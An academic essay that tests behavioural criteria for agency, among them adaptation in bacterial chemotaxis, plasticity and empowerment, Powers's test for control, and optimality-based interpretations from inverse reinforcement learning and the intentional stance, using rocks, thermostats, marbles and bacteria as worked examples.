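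In *Transient response to chemotactic stimuli in Escherichia coli*, Berg and Tedesco (1975) found that tethered cells changed direction at random, about once a second on average. When the researchers added an attractant, the cells turned in one direction for many seconds.

This effect wears off even if the attractant stays. In *Adaptation Kinetics in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Block, Segall and Berg (1983) used an attractant that the cells could not digest. After at least five minutes to adapt, the cells changed direction as often in a low concentration as in one about ten times higher. When the concentration was rising exponentially, the cells spent more of their time rotating in the running direction until the rise ended.

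Block and colleagues could account for these changes with a signal proportional to the difference between the fraction of the cell's receptors that currently have attractant bound and the average of that fraction over the recent past. In a constant concentration, the average comes to equal the current fraction and the signal disappears.

*The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* reports that recovery takes around ten minutes after a large dose of the amino acid aspartate and a few seconds after a slight change. Recovery is often precise, but not for the amino acid serine. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, found that a cell's recovery time varies strongly with its protein levels, but the precision of its recovery does not.

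It is tempting to conclude that the bacterium has changed its rule, since it no longer reacts to a concentration that it reacted to a few minutes before. But a fixed rule can produce the same recovery. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* models the rate of starting to tumble as a baseline plus a weighted sum of past concentrations. In the adaptive version of the model, the positive and negative weights cancel, so a constant concentration has no effect. If the concentration jumps by c at time 0, the model implies that the tumbling rate changes by

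−kc(t/τ)e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the length of the memory and k is the sensitivity, provided that the rate does not reach zero. The dip is deepest at time τ, and by 5τ it has shrunk to about a tenth of that depth. The weights never change, so this is a Class II system.

Even a rock shows this kind of recovery if we record the heat flowing into it instead of its temperature. The flow is proportional to the air temperature minus the rock's temperature, which is a weighted average of recent air temperatures. The flow therefore depends on the present minus the recent past, like the signal Block and colleagues describe. If we suddenly warm the air by 10 degrees, the flow jumps and then gradually falls to zero. If we warm the air steadily by 1 degree an hour, a rock with a time constant of 2 hours ends up 2 degrees cooler than the air, and the flow stays constant until the warming stops.

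We can also describe this as a changing rule. Let the output be the air temperature minus an offset, and let the offset grow by 0.08 times each output. This is *integral feedback*, in which a system adds up its past outputs and uses the total to correct the next one. Bacteria do this by methylation, attaching small chemical groups to their receptors. One description puts the system in Class II and the other in Class III, but both give exactly the same f, so a behavioural criterion can't distinguish them. An observer who opened the cell might prefer the changing rule, and Kagan and colleagues, who distrust behaviour as evidence of agency, could accept that preference.

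The probe test gives a clearer answer. A large dose of attractant can stop a cell from tumbling altogether, and a second dose during that time cannot reduce the tumbling any further. The effect of the second dose therefore depends on the first, and the bacterium passes. Our verdicts are as follows:

| Case | Fits the Class III equations | Response to a probe depends on history |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | No |
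| Candle flame | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat with two limits | Yes | Yes |
| Swimming bacterium | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium passes the probe test and the rock fails it, so the test may be a reasonable necessary condition for agency. But it gives no reason to rank the bacterium above the flame.

### Plasticity and empowerment

Another approach is to measure how strongly a system and its surroundings influence each other. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) does this with two quantities. *Plasticity* measures how much a system's inputs influence its outputs. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much its outputs influence its later inputs.

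Both are sums of mutual information, measured in bits. I(X; Y | Z) is the mutual information between X and Y for someone who already knows Z. If each input comes just before the output at the same step, then over a whole record

plasticity = Σ I(u₁, …, uₜ; yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

empowerment = Σ I(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; uₜ | u₁, …, uₜ₋₁).

Abel and colleagues extend both definitions to any stretch of the record. They also take the highest plasticity across a chosen set of surroundings and the highest empowerment across a chosen set of systems. Either set may have only one member.

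They prove that a system's plasticity equals the empowerment of its surroundings, and vice versa. They also show that a system's own plasticity and empowerment limit each other. If every input and output is a single bit, the two cannot add up to more than 1 bit per step. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the light is random and the lever does nothing, while in the last room, the lever controls the light completely. As the mouse moves toward the last room, it gains control of the light but receives less new information from it.

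Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. We can test this by calculating both for some simple systems.

A completely inert rock, whose recorded output is always 0, has zero plasticity because there is no uncertainty about its output for the inputs to reduce. Its empowerment is also zero because a constant output provides no information about later inputs.

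Suppose a device repeats each one-bit input as its output, and the inputs are tosses of a fair coin. Each output then has 1 bit of uncertainty, and learning the input removes all of it, so the device has a plasticity of 1 bit per step. It has no empowerment, because the coin tosses don't depend on its outputs.

Suppose instead that the surroundings respond to the device, so that each input matches the last output with probability 0.9. The device now seems to have some influence, but its empowerment is still zero. Its past outputs are identical to its past inputs, which the formula treats as already known. Only if the device also makes random errors, repeating its input just 90 per cent of the time, do both quantities rise above zero. In bits per step, after the first step, our results are:

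| System | Surroundings | Plasticity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert rock | Any | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect repeater | Coin tosses | 1 | 0 |
| Perfect repeater | Match its last output 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0 |
| Repeater that errs 10% of the time | Match its last output 90% of the time | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The third row illustrates a general problem. Abel and colleagues show that deterministic surroundings force a system's plasticity to zero. Because empowerment mirrors plasticity, a deterministic system must also have zero empowerment. A thermostat that never makes an error would then have no empowerment, even though it warms the room. Adding a faulty contact could make it count as an agent.

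We could avoid this by taking the highest empowerment across all systems that could replace the thermostat, including random ones. But empowerment would then depend only on the heater and the room, so an empty box wired to the same heater would have as much empowerment as the thermostat.

Another problem is that the proposed definition counts real rocks and all flickering flames as agents. A rock's temperature, for example, responds to the air around it, fluctuates slightly at random, and slightly affects that air, so both quantities are above zero.

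Requiring a minimum level of plasticity would not help. A minimum that excluded a rock would probably exclude a thermostat too, because a rock's temperature can carry more bits per reading than a thermostat's switch. The lower limit on information crossing a blanket has the same problem.

The two quantities are also unaffected by the direction of an influence. If we replace the erring repeater, which usually preserves its input, with a device that reverses its input 90 per cent of the time, both values stay at 0.21. We therefore can't tell from a score of 0.21 whether a system holds its surroundings steady or disturbs them.

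## Testing whether a system controls something

A system *controls* a variable if it keeps the variable near some value, called the *reference*, by opposing *disturbances* that would otherwise change it. A thermostat, for example, controls the temperature of a room, and we can test this directly. The reference might be 20 degrees, and an open window is a disturbance.

### A thermostat with a gain of 99

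The algebra is simpler for a thermostat that adjusts the heating smoothly than for one that switches it on and off. Let the input u be the number of degrees by which the room is above 20. Let the output y be the number of degrees by which the thermostat's adjustments warm the room, so that y is negative when it turns the heating down. If d is the change that an outside disturbance would cause by itself, the room obeys

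u = y + d.

Suppose the thermostat's rule is

y = −99u.

Substituting gives u = d/100 and y = −0.99d. If the weather alone would cool the room by 10 degrees, the thermostat adds 9.9 degrees of heating, and the room ends up 0.1 degrees too cold.

The *loop gain* is the effect of the input on the output multiplied by the effect of the output on the input, here −99 × 1. Feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by 1 minus the loop gain. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, uses the loop gain to classify how any system relates to its surroundings. If it is zero, the disturbance has its full effect. If it is positive, the system amplifies the effect; a loop gain of +0.9, for example, makes it ten times as large. If it is negative, the system opposes the disturbance. Powers estimated that people in his experiments typically had a loop gain of −30 or below, which leaves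 at most about 3 per cent of a disturbance's effect.

A system with a strong gain is stable only if its output changes gradually. If our thermostat applied its rule in full at every step, an error of 0.1 degrees would produce a correction of 9.9 degrees, then one of about 980 degrees the other way, and so on. Powers prevents this by moving the output only a fraction of the way towards its new value at each step. For a gain of 99, the best fraction is one hundredth, and at one fiftieth or more the system swings without settling.

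The loop gain also depends on the surroundings. If someone wires the same thermostat to an air conditioner, so that a call for heat cools the room, the loop gain becomes positive and the temperature moves away from the set point, even though the thermostat's behaviour f has not changed. A behavioural criterion based on control must therefore specify the surroundings in which the system is supposed to control something.

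### Powers's test

In Powers's experiments, a person used a stick to move a bar of light up and down a screen, while a computer added a slowly varying random disturbance to the bar's position. In one version there were four bars, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other, and the person chose one bar to hold still. An observer can find out which one as follows:

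1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Disturb that variable.
3. Calculate how much it would move if the system's output took no account of the disturbance, and compare this with how much it does move.
4. Block the system's sensing of the variable, and see whether it now moves freely.

Powers predicted how much each bar would vary by adding the variance expected from the stick's movements to the variance expected from the disturbance. He then gave each bar a score, which was zero if it varied as much as predicted and negative if it varied less. The controlled bar typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the controlled bar with cardboard, the person could no longer control it, but covering the other bars made no difference.

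The controlled variable can be hard to guess. Some people kept two bars level with each other while both wandered up and down. Neither bar would pass the test, but the difference between their heights would. Powers counted at least 16 features of the four-bar display that someone could control with the stick. An observer who tests all 16 in short runs may find one that looks steady by chance.

A thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, which we could similarly mistake for the average temperature of the room. The average stays steady only as long as the two move together. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) describes how a candle burning near a thermostat makes it turn the heating down, so the rest of the room gets colder. To block the sensing, we could enclose the sensor in an insulated box kept at 20 degrees. The heating would then stay at its usual level,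 and the weather would cool the room by the full 10 degrees.

Kennaway adds that the disturbance must be small and slow enough for the system to handle. If we remove a wall in January, the room will freeze even with the heater at full power.

### Why a passive record misleads

Suppose the thermostat is slightly erratic, perhaps because a valve sticks, so that its output includes random noise n:

y = −99u + n.

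Combining this with u = y + d gives

u = (n + d)/100

y = (n − 99d)/100.

An observer who has only a record of u and y might fit a straight line to find the thermostat's rule. If the noise and the disturbance are independent, the slope of y against u in a long record is

(var n − 99 var d)/(var n + var d),

where var stands for variance. When the weather causes nearly all the variation, the slope is about −99, which is correct. When the thermostat's own noise causes nearly all of it, the slope is about +1, because the room simply warms and cools with the heating. The observer has then recovered the rule for the room instead of the rule for the thermostat. If the two variances are equal, the slope is −49. If the noise has 99 times the variance of the disturbance, the slope is zero, and the thermostat seems to ignore the temperature.

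A longer record only gives the wrong slope more precisely. Engineers call the task of fitting a model to a system inside a feedback loop *closed-loop identification*. One standard remedy is to add a known signal from outside the loop. Suppose an experimenter varies a small electric fire on a schedule unrelated to the weather or the valve. For every degree the fire alone would warm the room, the room warms by 0.01 degrees and the thermostat removes 0.99 degrees of heating. The ratio of these two responses is −99, however noisy the valve is. Random variation still blurs the estimate, but a longer record reduces this error.

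Kennaway shows that correlations can fail to reveal how a control system works, even when it has no noise. He simulated a controller that changes its output at a rate proportional to the difference between the reference and the sensed value. Over 1,000 seconds, the sensed value varied only about a twenty-third as much as the disturbance. The correlation between the output and the sensed value was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although the controller could sense the disturbance only through its effect on the sensed value.

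The correlation is near zero because this controller's error is proportional to the rate of change of its output. A quantity that stays within limits passes through each value about as often on the way up as on the way down, so in the long run it has no correlation with its own rate of change. Many methods that infer causes from correlations rely on the assumption, known as Faithfulness, that a cause and its direct effect will be correlated. Kennaway argues that no such method can be applied to control systems.

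Powers found the same pattern in people. The correlation between the positions of the controlled bar and the stick was usually below 0.1, while the correlation between the stick and the invisible disturbance was usually above 0.99. According to an article in The Psychologist, perceptual control theory, which grew out of Powers's work, predicts no reliable statistical relation between input and output. But the prediction does not hold for every controller. Without noise, our thermostat's output is exactly −99 times its input, so the correlation is −1. A lack of correlation does not prove control either, because an unplugged thermostat's output would also be uncorrelated with its input.

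### The behavioural illusion

The strong relation between the thermostat's output and the disturbance tells us little about the thermostat. With a gain of 99, the output is −0.99d, and with a gain of 999, it is −0.999d, so a tenfold difference in gain has almost no effect on the relation. If we instead make the heater half as effective, the thermostat has to call for about twice as much heating to oppose the same weather, so it looks about twice as sensitive to the cold even though only the heater has changed.

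When control is good, the relation between disturbance and output mainly reflects how the output affects the input, and reveals little about the system itself. Powers calls this the "behavioral illusion". His example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. As a bug moves past, the bird turns its head by the same angle, which keeps the bug's image in the same place on its retina. The angles match so exactly because of the geometry of light, and they would still match if the bird's nervous system became somewhat more or less responsive.

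Powers tested this by changing the stick so that it had three times as much effect on the bar at the edges of its range as at the centre. People's stick movements followed the curve he had calculated from this change alone, and most people noticed nothing different. He makes a similar argument about an animal that presses a lever for food. If the animal controls how much food it gets, doubling the number of presses needed for each pellet should double its rate of pressing. If the experimenter gives it free pellets, it should press less, and stop when the free food reaches the amount it had been earning. Powers says both predictions agree with what experimenters had observed. A psychologist could mistake these changes for learning, even though the animal is controlling the same variable throughout.

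### A marble in a bowl

A marble at the bottom of a bowl resists every push and rolls back afterwards, but few people would say that the bowl controls where it is. To apply the test, treat the bowl as the system, the marble's distance u from the bottom as the input, and the sideways force y on the marble as the output. For small distances,

y = −ku,

where k is the marble's weight divided by the bowl's radius of curvature. Apart from the number and the units, this is the thermostat's rule.

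If the bowl's radius of curvature is 10 centimetres, a steady sideways push equal to a hundredth of the marble's weight moves the marble 1 millimetre. On a level table, the same push would send it rolling off the edge, so the bowl passes the comparison. The fact that physics predicts the 1 millimetre movement exactly doesn't disqualify the bowl, because physics also predicts the thermostat's error of 0.1 degrees if we include the wiring in the calculation. We have to leave out the system's response in both cases or in neither.

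Kennaway offers two ways to exclude the marble. The first is that the marble stays displaced for as long as the push lasts, whereas his simulated controller eventually removes the whole error. But this would also exclude our thermostat, which never removes the last 0.1 degrees, and another of Kennaway's own controllers, which also leaves an error. Allowing small errors wouldn't solve this, because a more sharply curved bowl would leave a smaller error than many controllers do. The second is that a control system draws on a source of energy. This does exclude the marble, and we can check it from outside by measuring the force and the movement, because the marble never returns more energy than the pushes put in. However, whether the thermostat qualifies would again depend on whether the power supply is inside the boundary.

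Blocking the sensing is a more helpful test. We can keep the thermostat's sensor at 20 degrees while the room cools and the heater keeps running. We can't hide the marble's position from the bowl like this. Lifting the marble out of the bowl would hide its position, but it would also remove the bowl's force on it.

It is debatable whether this relies on knowledge of the inside. If we count the block as another input, the thermostat and the bowl have different input-output rules, and a behavioural criterion can separate them. But someone who had never seen a bowl could not be sure they had tried every block. In practice we stop trying blocks because we know how bowls work. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, report that philosophers have also excluded a ball in a bowl by looking inside. Ernest Nagel did so because it has no internal parts that respond to one another,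 and Ernst Mayr because natural laws alone govern it, with no internal program.

### The flame and the other cases

A candle flame straightens after a draught, but the test depends on what the flame does during the draught. If hot gas rises at 1 metre per second and the draught blows at 0.2 metres per second, the flame leans about 11 degrees until the draught stops. It would lean just as far if it did nothing to counter the draught, so we can rule out the flame as a controller without knowing anything about its inside.

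The length of the wick is harder to deal with. Many candles have a plaited wick that curls as it burns, so any excess length reaches the edge of the flame and burns off. This opposes a disturbance, so the candle passes the comparison, and we have to exclude it in the same way as the marble. We can't hide the wick's length from the flame without moving the wick. The rock is similar if we warm it with a lamp, because it loses heat faster as it gets hotter.

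If we carry the bacterium back down a sugar gradient, it tends to climb again. We can block its sensing of the gradient by adding enough sugar everywhere to saturate its receptors, and it then wanders in no particular direction. Its control is weak, since a gentle current would sweep it away. Its reference is something like the highest concentration it can reach, rather than a fixed value.

| Case | Variable | Opposes a disturbance while it lasts | Opposition stops when we block sensing |
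|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Position | Yes | No separate sensing found |
| Rock under a lamp | Its temperature | Yes | No separate sensing found |
| Candle flame | Lean | No | Not needed |
| Candle flame | Length of wick | Yes | No separate sensing found |
| Thermostat | Temperature at sensor | Yes | Yes |
| Swimming bacterium | Sugar concentration | Weakly | Yes |

These are the verdicts that common sense requires, but without the block, a rock would look like a better controller than a bacterium.

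### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea tried to measure how goal-directed a movement is, rather than decide whether it is goal-directed. They used two properties that Nagel and others had associated with goals. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is the ability to find such a path from different starting points. It is unrelated to the plasticity that Abel and colleagues measure in bits.

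To measure persistence, they count the moves that bring the system closer to the goal and correct for chance:

persistence = (G/N − R)/(1 − R).

Here N is the number of moves, G is the number of moves towards the goal, and R is the fraction that would be towards the goal if the system moved at random. A system that moves at random scores 0 on average, and one that always approaches the goal scores 1.

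In this test, plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds 2 centimetres to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

Lee and McShea applied both measures to recordings of *E. coli* swimming in a channel along which the concentration of an attractant rose steadily. Across most of the channel, about 52 per cent of the half-second moves went up the gradient, giving a persistence of about 0.04. Plasticity was 0.714 for cells heading for one line across the channel and 0.502 for another line further up. These figures may overstate the bacteria's plasticity, because they include only cells that reached the line while the camera was following them, and even a cell swimming at random would have to take a fairly direct path to do that. Lee and McShea acknowledged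 that short paths were more likely to enter the data, but saw no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope.

In another test, a person moved one finger along a grid to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. Over 40 runs, persistence ranged from 0.08 to about 0.47 at distances of up to 12 grid units. It was higher within about four units of the source, where the person could feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.176, partly because the person had to search much of the plate before feeling anything.

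A marble in a bowl of thick oil would roll straight to the bottom without overshooting, so every move would be towards the goal and every path would be as short as possible.

| System | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | About 0.04 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Person searching for heat | 0.08 to 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Marble in oil (our calculation) | 1 | 1 |

A rock cooling to air temperature also scores 1 on both, if we count temperature changes as moves. This is consistent with Lee and McShea's view that the measures cannot identify a goal-directed system by themselves and that we have to know where the goal is before using them. They also warn against comparing the bacteria with the person, because the two tasks were so different. The measures may be useful for comparing two strains of bacteria in the same channel, but a high score is not evidence of agency.

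### When a trial gives the wrong answer

Nagel and others hoped that persistence and plasticity would define goal-directedness. Because of cases like Scheffler's cat, the definition has to refer to what a system *would* do. Tugby argues that such definitions face the same counterexamples as attempts to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen in a trial. Philosophers call the three main kinds of counterexample finks, antidotes and mimickers. The first two columns of examples below follow Tugby, and we added the thermostats.

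| Problem | Disposition | Goal | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink: the trial removes the property | A machine cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it | Someone means to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock | A safety switch turns the thermostat off when a window opens |
| Antidote: something outside prevents the result | Boron rods stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium | Strange shadows disorientate a bird of prey | A neighbour opens more windows whenever the heater comes on |
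| Mimicker: something else produces the result | A sturdy foam dish makes a noise when struck, and someone who hates the noise tears it up | A bird that is trying to kill its prey always wounds it instead | A caretaker lights a stove whenever a room with a broken thermostat cools |

Powers's test deals with some of these. Blocking the broken thermostat's sensor makes no difference to the room, which shows that something else is controlling the temperature. Moving a working thermostat to another building removes the neighbour's influence. But if the safety switch is inside the thermostat, it is part of f, and by a behavioural criterion the thermostat does not control the temperature against open windows, though it might still control it against cold weather. Similarly, we could discover the person's goal by trying a less intimidating lock, but only if we thought to try one.

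To deal with finks in the case of dispositions, David Lewis proposed asking what would happen if the object kept the relevant internal property throughout the trial. Tugby considers extending this remedy to goals. It would not help with antidotes, which leave internal properties unchanged, and a behavioural criterion could not use it because the remedy refers to internal properties.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered adding to the definition that the system would reach its goal if there were no obstacles. Tugby replies that nobody could list every possible obstacle, and that if an obstacle is whatever prevents success, the definition means only that the system would succeed unless something stopped it.

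Kennaway requires that a disturbance be one the system can handle, so someone defending a supposed controller could excuse any failure by saying that the disturbance was too large or too fast. We should therefore state in advance which disturbances the system is supposed to handle. For a thermostat, these might be outdoor temperature changes of up to 10 degrees that take at least an hour. If the room's temperature follows the outdoor temperature during such a change, the thermostat has failed the test.

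## Why every system can be read as pursuing a goal

Keeping a variable steady is only one kind of goal. A chess player wants to win, and Powers's test has no obvious way to detect that. A broader criterion would count a system as an agent if its behaviour is optimal for some goal, meaning that no other behaviour would achieve the goal better. But every system, even a rock, meets this criterion.

### Rewards that fit anything

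In reinforcement learning, a goal usually takes the form of a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action the system might take in each situation. The optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward in the long run. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from a policy to a reward function that would explain it.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. A reward that is zero everywhere always does, because every policy then earns the same amount. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell dealt with such trivial answers by turning the choice of reward into an optimisation problem, in which they looked for the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This is sensible if we already know that the policy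 belongs to an expert with a goal, but it doesn't help us find out whether there is a goal, because the method assumes one.

We can apply this to the rock in the chamber by treating its next temperature as its action. Its policy is then the equation the engineer recovered. This policy is optimal if the reward is always zero, but so is the policy of an imaginary rock that heats up in cold air.

We could exclude such ties by requiring the system to do better than every alternative, but another reward meets that requirement too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines, for any policy, a reward that is 1 whenever the system does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The rock earns 1 at every step by following its cooling equation, and anything that departs from the equation earns less.

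Abel and colleagues give less formal examples. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees seems to have that as its goal, and a rock might have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

### Environments with a success signal

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a precise version of the criterion, inspired by Dennett. It describes a system as a *transducer*, which produces an output with certain probabilities, takes an input, and becomes another transducer for the next step. For example, when a thermostat whose heater is on reads 22 degrees, it becomes a transducer whose next output is "off". A transducer contains the same information as f. The paper assumes that the observer knows all of this information, so the problems it identifies do not come from a lack of data.

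The system interacts with a *teleo-environment*, a second transducer that takes the system's outputs and returns its inputs. At each step the teleo-environment also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system can't see. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher chance of getting at least one "success".

Suppose success has a 50 per cent chance at each step when the room is at 20 degrees, and never occurs otherwise. A thermostat that keeps the room at 20 degrees for three steps has an 87.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.5³) of at least one success, compared with 50 per cent for one that keeps it there for a single step.

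The teleo-environment represents what an observer takes the system to believe and want, and it can differ from the system's real surroundings. For example, a thermostat lying in a drawer can be optimal for an imaginary room. Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the surroundings as known and looks only for the goal, but here the observer may invent both.

### Two results about optimal systems

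McGregor and colleagues first show that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. Any system can be interpreted as acting in an environment they call "doom", where every policy has zero chance of success. Every policy is therefore optimal, just as it is when the reward is always zero.

The second result is that the deterministic systems are exactly those that are *uniquely* optimal for some environment, so that the goal and beliefs alone determine what the system does. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs.

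A two-action example shows why a random system can't be uniquely optimal. Suppose a device presses the left of two levers with probability 0.7 and the right with probability 0.3. Success follows the left lever 90 per cent of the time and the right lever 50 per cent of the time. The device succeeds with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78,

while a device that always presses left succeeds with probability 0.9. If both levers work 90 per cent of the time, the two devices tie. The random device's chance is an average of the chances for the two levers, and an average can't exceed the larger of them. There is therefore always a device that makes this choice without randomness and does at least as well. The same argument applies to a random choice at any later step, if we hold the rest of the policy fixed.

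McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some environment by constructing that environment from the system's rule. The environment supplies random inputs and gives success with probability 3/4 at each step, as long as every output so far has matched the rule. After the first mismatch, success becomes impossible. The system always follows its own rule, so its chance of going n steps without success is (1/4)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the system is certain to succeed eventually.

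Any other system has some chance of failing. Suppose the inputs "cold" and "warm" are equally likely, and another system differs from a thermostat only in its second output when the first input is "cold". It fails if the first step brings no success, the first input is "cold", and the second step brings no success either. The probability of failure is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/32, so the system succeeds with probability 31/32, which is good but not optimal.

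We can build the same environment around the rock if we round its temperature and the air's to tenths of a degree. The rock then behaves as if it believed that cooling a tenth of a degree too fast would ruin its chances for ever. Applying both results to our four cases and a tossed coin gives these verdicts:

| Case | Optimal for some environment | Uniquely optimal for some environment |
|---|---|---|
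| Rock that follows its equation exactly | Yes | Yes |
| Candle flame that flickers at random | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes |
| Swimming bacterium | Yes | No |
| Tossed coin | Yes | No |

Every system meets the weaker criterion. Deterministic systems also meet the stronger one but random systems don't, so the rock passes and the bacterium fails. These results depend on where we draw the system's boundary. The bacterium passes if we count its molecular noise as an input, and a real rock fails if we include the tiny random fluctuations in its temperature.

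McGregor and colleagues call the second result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because one might have hoped that optimal systems would behave distinctively. In the companion paper, they say their work calls into question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. The theorem alone does not justify that doubt, because the observer may use any environment. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They also suspect that the environment built around a system's own rule will rarely, if ever, give a fruitful explanation of a real agent.

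### Optimal among limited systems

The second result can fail if we compare a system only with others that share its limitations. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle from game theory about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with identical exits. The driver needs to take the second exit but has no memory, so they can't tell whether they have passed the first.

A driver who always continues never gets off, and one who always exits leaves at the first exit, which is too soon. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of taking the second is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal strategy for a driver with no memory, although a driver who could count to two would succeed every time.

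Random tumbling could be the bacterium's best policy if we compare it only with systems that also have a short memory and can't tell left from right. But someone has to decide which competitors to include, and a rock is uniquely optimal in a class that contains only the rock. Any choice of class would therefore need a justification that doesn't depend on which systems we already consider agents. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limited rationality may explain why some interpretations are better than others, but say they have only begun to work on this.

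### How the attributed beliefs change

Even a silly interpretation can stay consistent over time. If we attribute beliefs to a rock, those beliefs should change sensibly as the rock receives new inputs, and McGregor and colleagues show that they can, with one peculiarity.

Suppose a system's first step has a 90 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, the system ends up in situation X, and if it fails, in situation Y. The system can't tell which situation it is in. It must then choose between action A, which succeeds only in X, and action B, which succeeds only in Y. A second success is worthless. Choosing B guarantees at least one success, because the system has already succeeded if it is in X. Choosing A leaves the chance at 90 per cent, even though ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives X a probability of 90 per cent, which seems to favour A.

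An optimal system therefore acts as if it had not yet succeeded, even when it probably has. In what McGregor and colleagues call *value-laden filtering*, the observer updates the attributed beliefs on the latest input and output, as Bayes's rule requires, and also on the assumption that success has not occurred. They prove that if a policy is optimal for an environment, it remains optimal after each step for the environment updated in this way. The observer can instead switch to an equivalent environment in which success happens at most once, where ordinary Bayesian updating is enough.

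The theorem also applies to the rock. After each reading, the environment built around the rock's equation becomes the same kind of environment for a rock at the new temperature. Bayesian updating of the beliefs we attribute to a system is therefore no evidence that the system has beliefs. The theorem's guarantee of Bayesian updating can fail for systems that are optimal only within a limited class, such as the absent-minded driver.

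### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. If this were true, anything that kept a room at a steady temperature would have to contain a model of the room. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out that the original proof covers only some regulators. They prove a different version that covers all regulators but implies less about what is inside them.

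They start with a set of good states, which the observer chooses. The system is a good regulator if there is a set of joint states of the system and its surroundings that contains only good states and that the two never leave once they enter it. The observer can then attribute to each internal state of the system the belief that the surroundings are in one of the states paired with it in that set.

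For example, suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and the good temperatures are 19 to 21. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, it cycles through 20, 21, 20 and 19. While the heater is on, the room is at 19 or 20, so the observer says that the thermostat believes the room is at one of those temperatures. While the heater is off, the observer says that the thermostat believes the room is at 20 or 21.

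These beliefs change consistently. If the heater is on and the room is at 19 or 20, the next temperature must be 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the heater goes off, and the new belief, "20 or 21", includes the true temperature. The belief is less precise than the reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget. They prove that a system is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that the goal is currently met. The theorem attributes beliefs to internal states, which a behavioural criterion must not depend on, but this thermostat's only internal state is whether the heater is on.

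A doorstop is also a good regulator if the goal is to keep a door open. It has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. They contrast it with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The beliefs attributed to the detective would reflect what the detective had learned. They place many other systems in between.

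Unfortunately, a rock can have attributed beliefs that change. Suppose that a rock with a time constant of 2 hours lies outdoors, where the air follows the same smooth temperature cycle every day and is warmest at 3 p.m. Let its goal be to stay within its usual daily range. Once the rock has settled into the cycle, it reaches its average temperature twice a day, at about 10.50 in the morning and 10.50 at night. By the theorem, we can say that a rock at that temperature believes it is one of those two times, and that it revises this belief as it warms or cools. (The example is ours.)

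Virgo and colleagues could reply that the rock is less involved with its surroundings than the detective is. They think interpretations become less trivial as a system becomes more "intertwined" with its environment through feedback in both directions, and the rock barely affects the air. But they do not define "intertwined" precisely or say how much feedback is enough. In their view, attributed goals and beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the system, though whether a given interpretation fits is a fact about the system.

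### Goals and planning

Strict optimality also excludes agents that make mistakes, such as a bad chess player who wants to win. To include them, we have to explain behaviour by both a goal and a way of pursuing it, which may be a poor one.

This was Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They wanted to know whether a program could learn what people want by watching them, given that people's mistakes follow systematic patterns. They split a policy into a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. They then proved that any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. For a thermostat, at least three degenerate pairs work:

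| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the thermostat's rule whatever the reward | Always 0 |
| Picks the output with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the thermostat's rule, otherwise 0 |
| Picks the output with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the thermostat's rule, otherwise 0 |

All three give the same f, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish between them. Such an experiment also can't rule out that a thermostat's goal is to keep rooms uncomfortable and that it fails completely.

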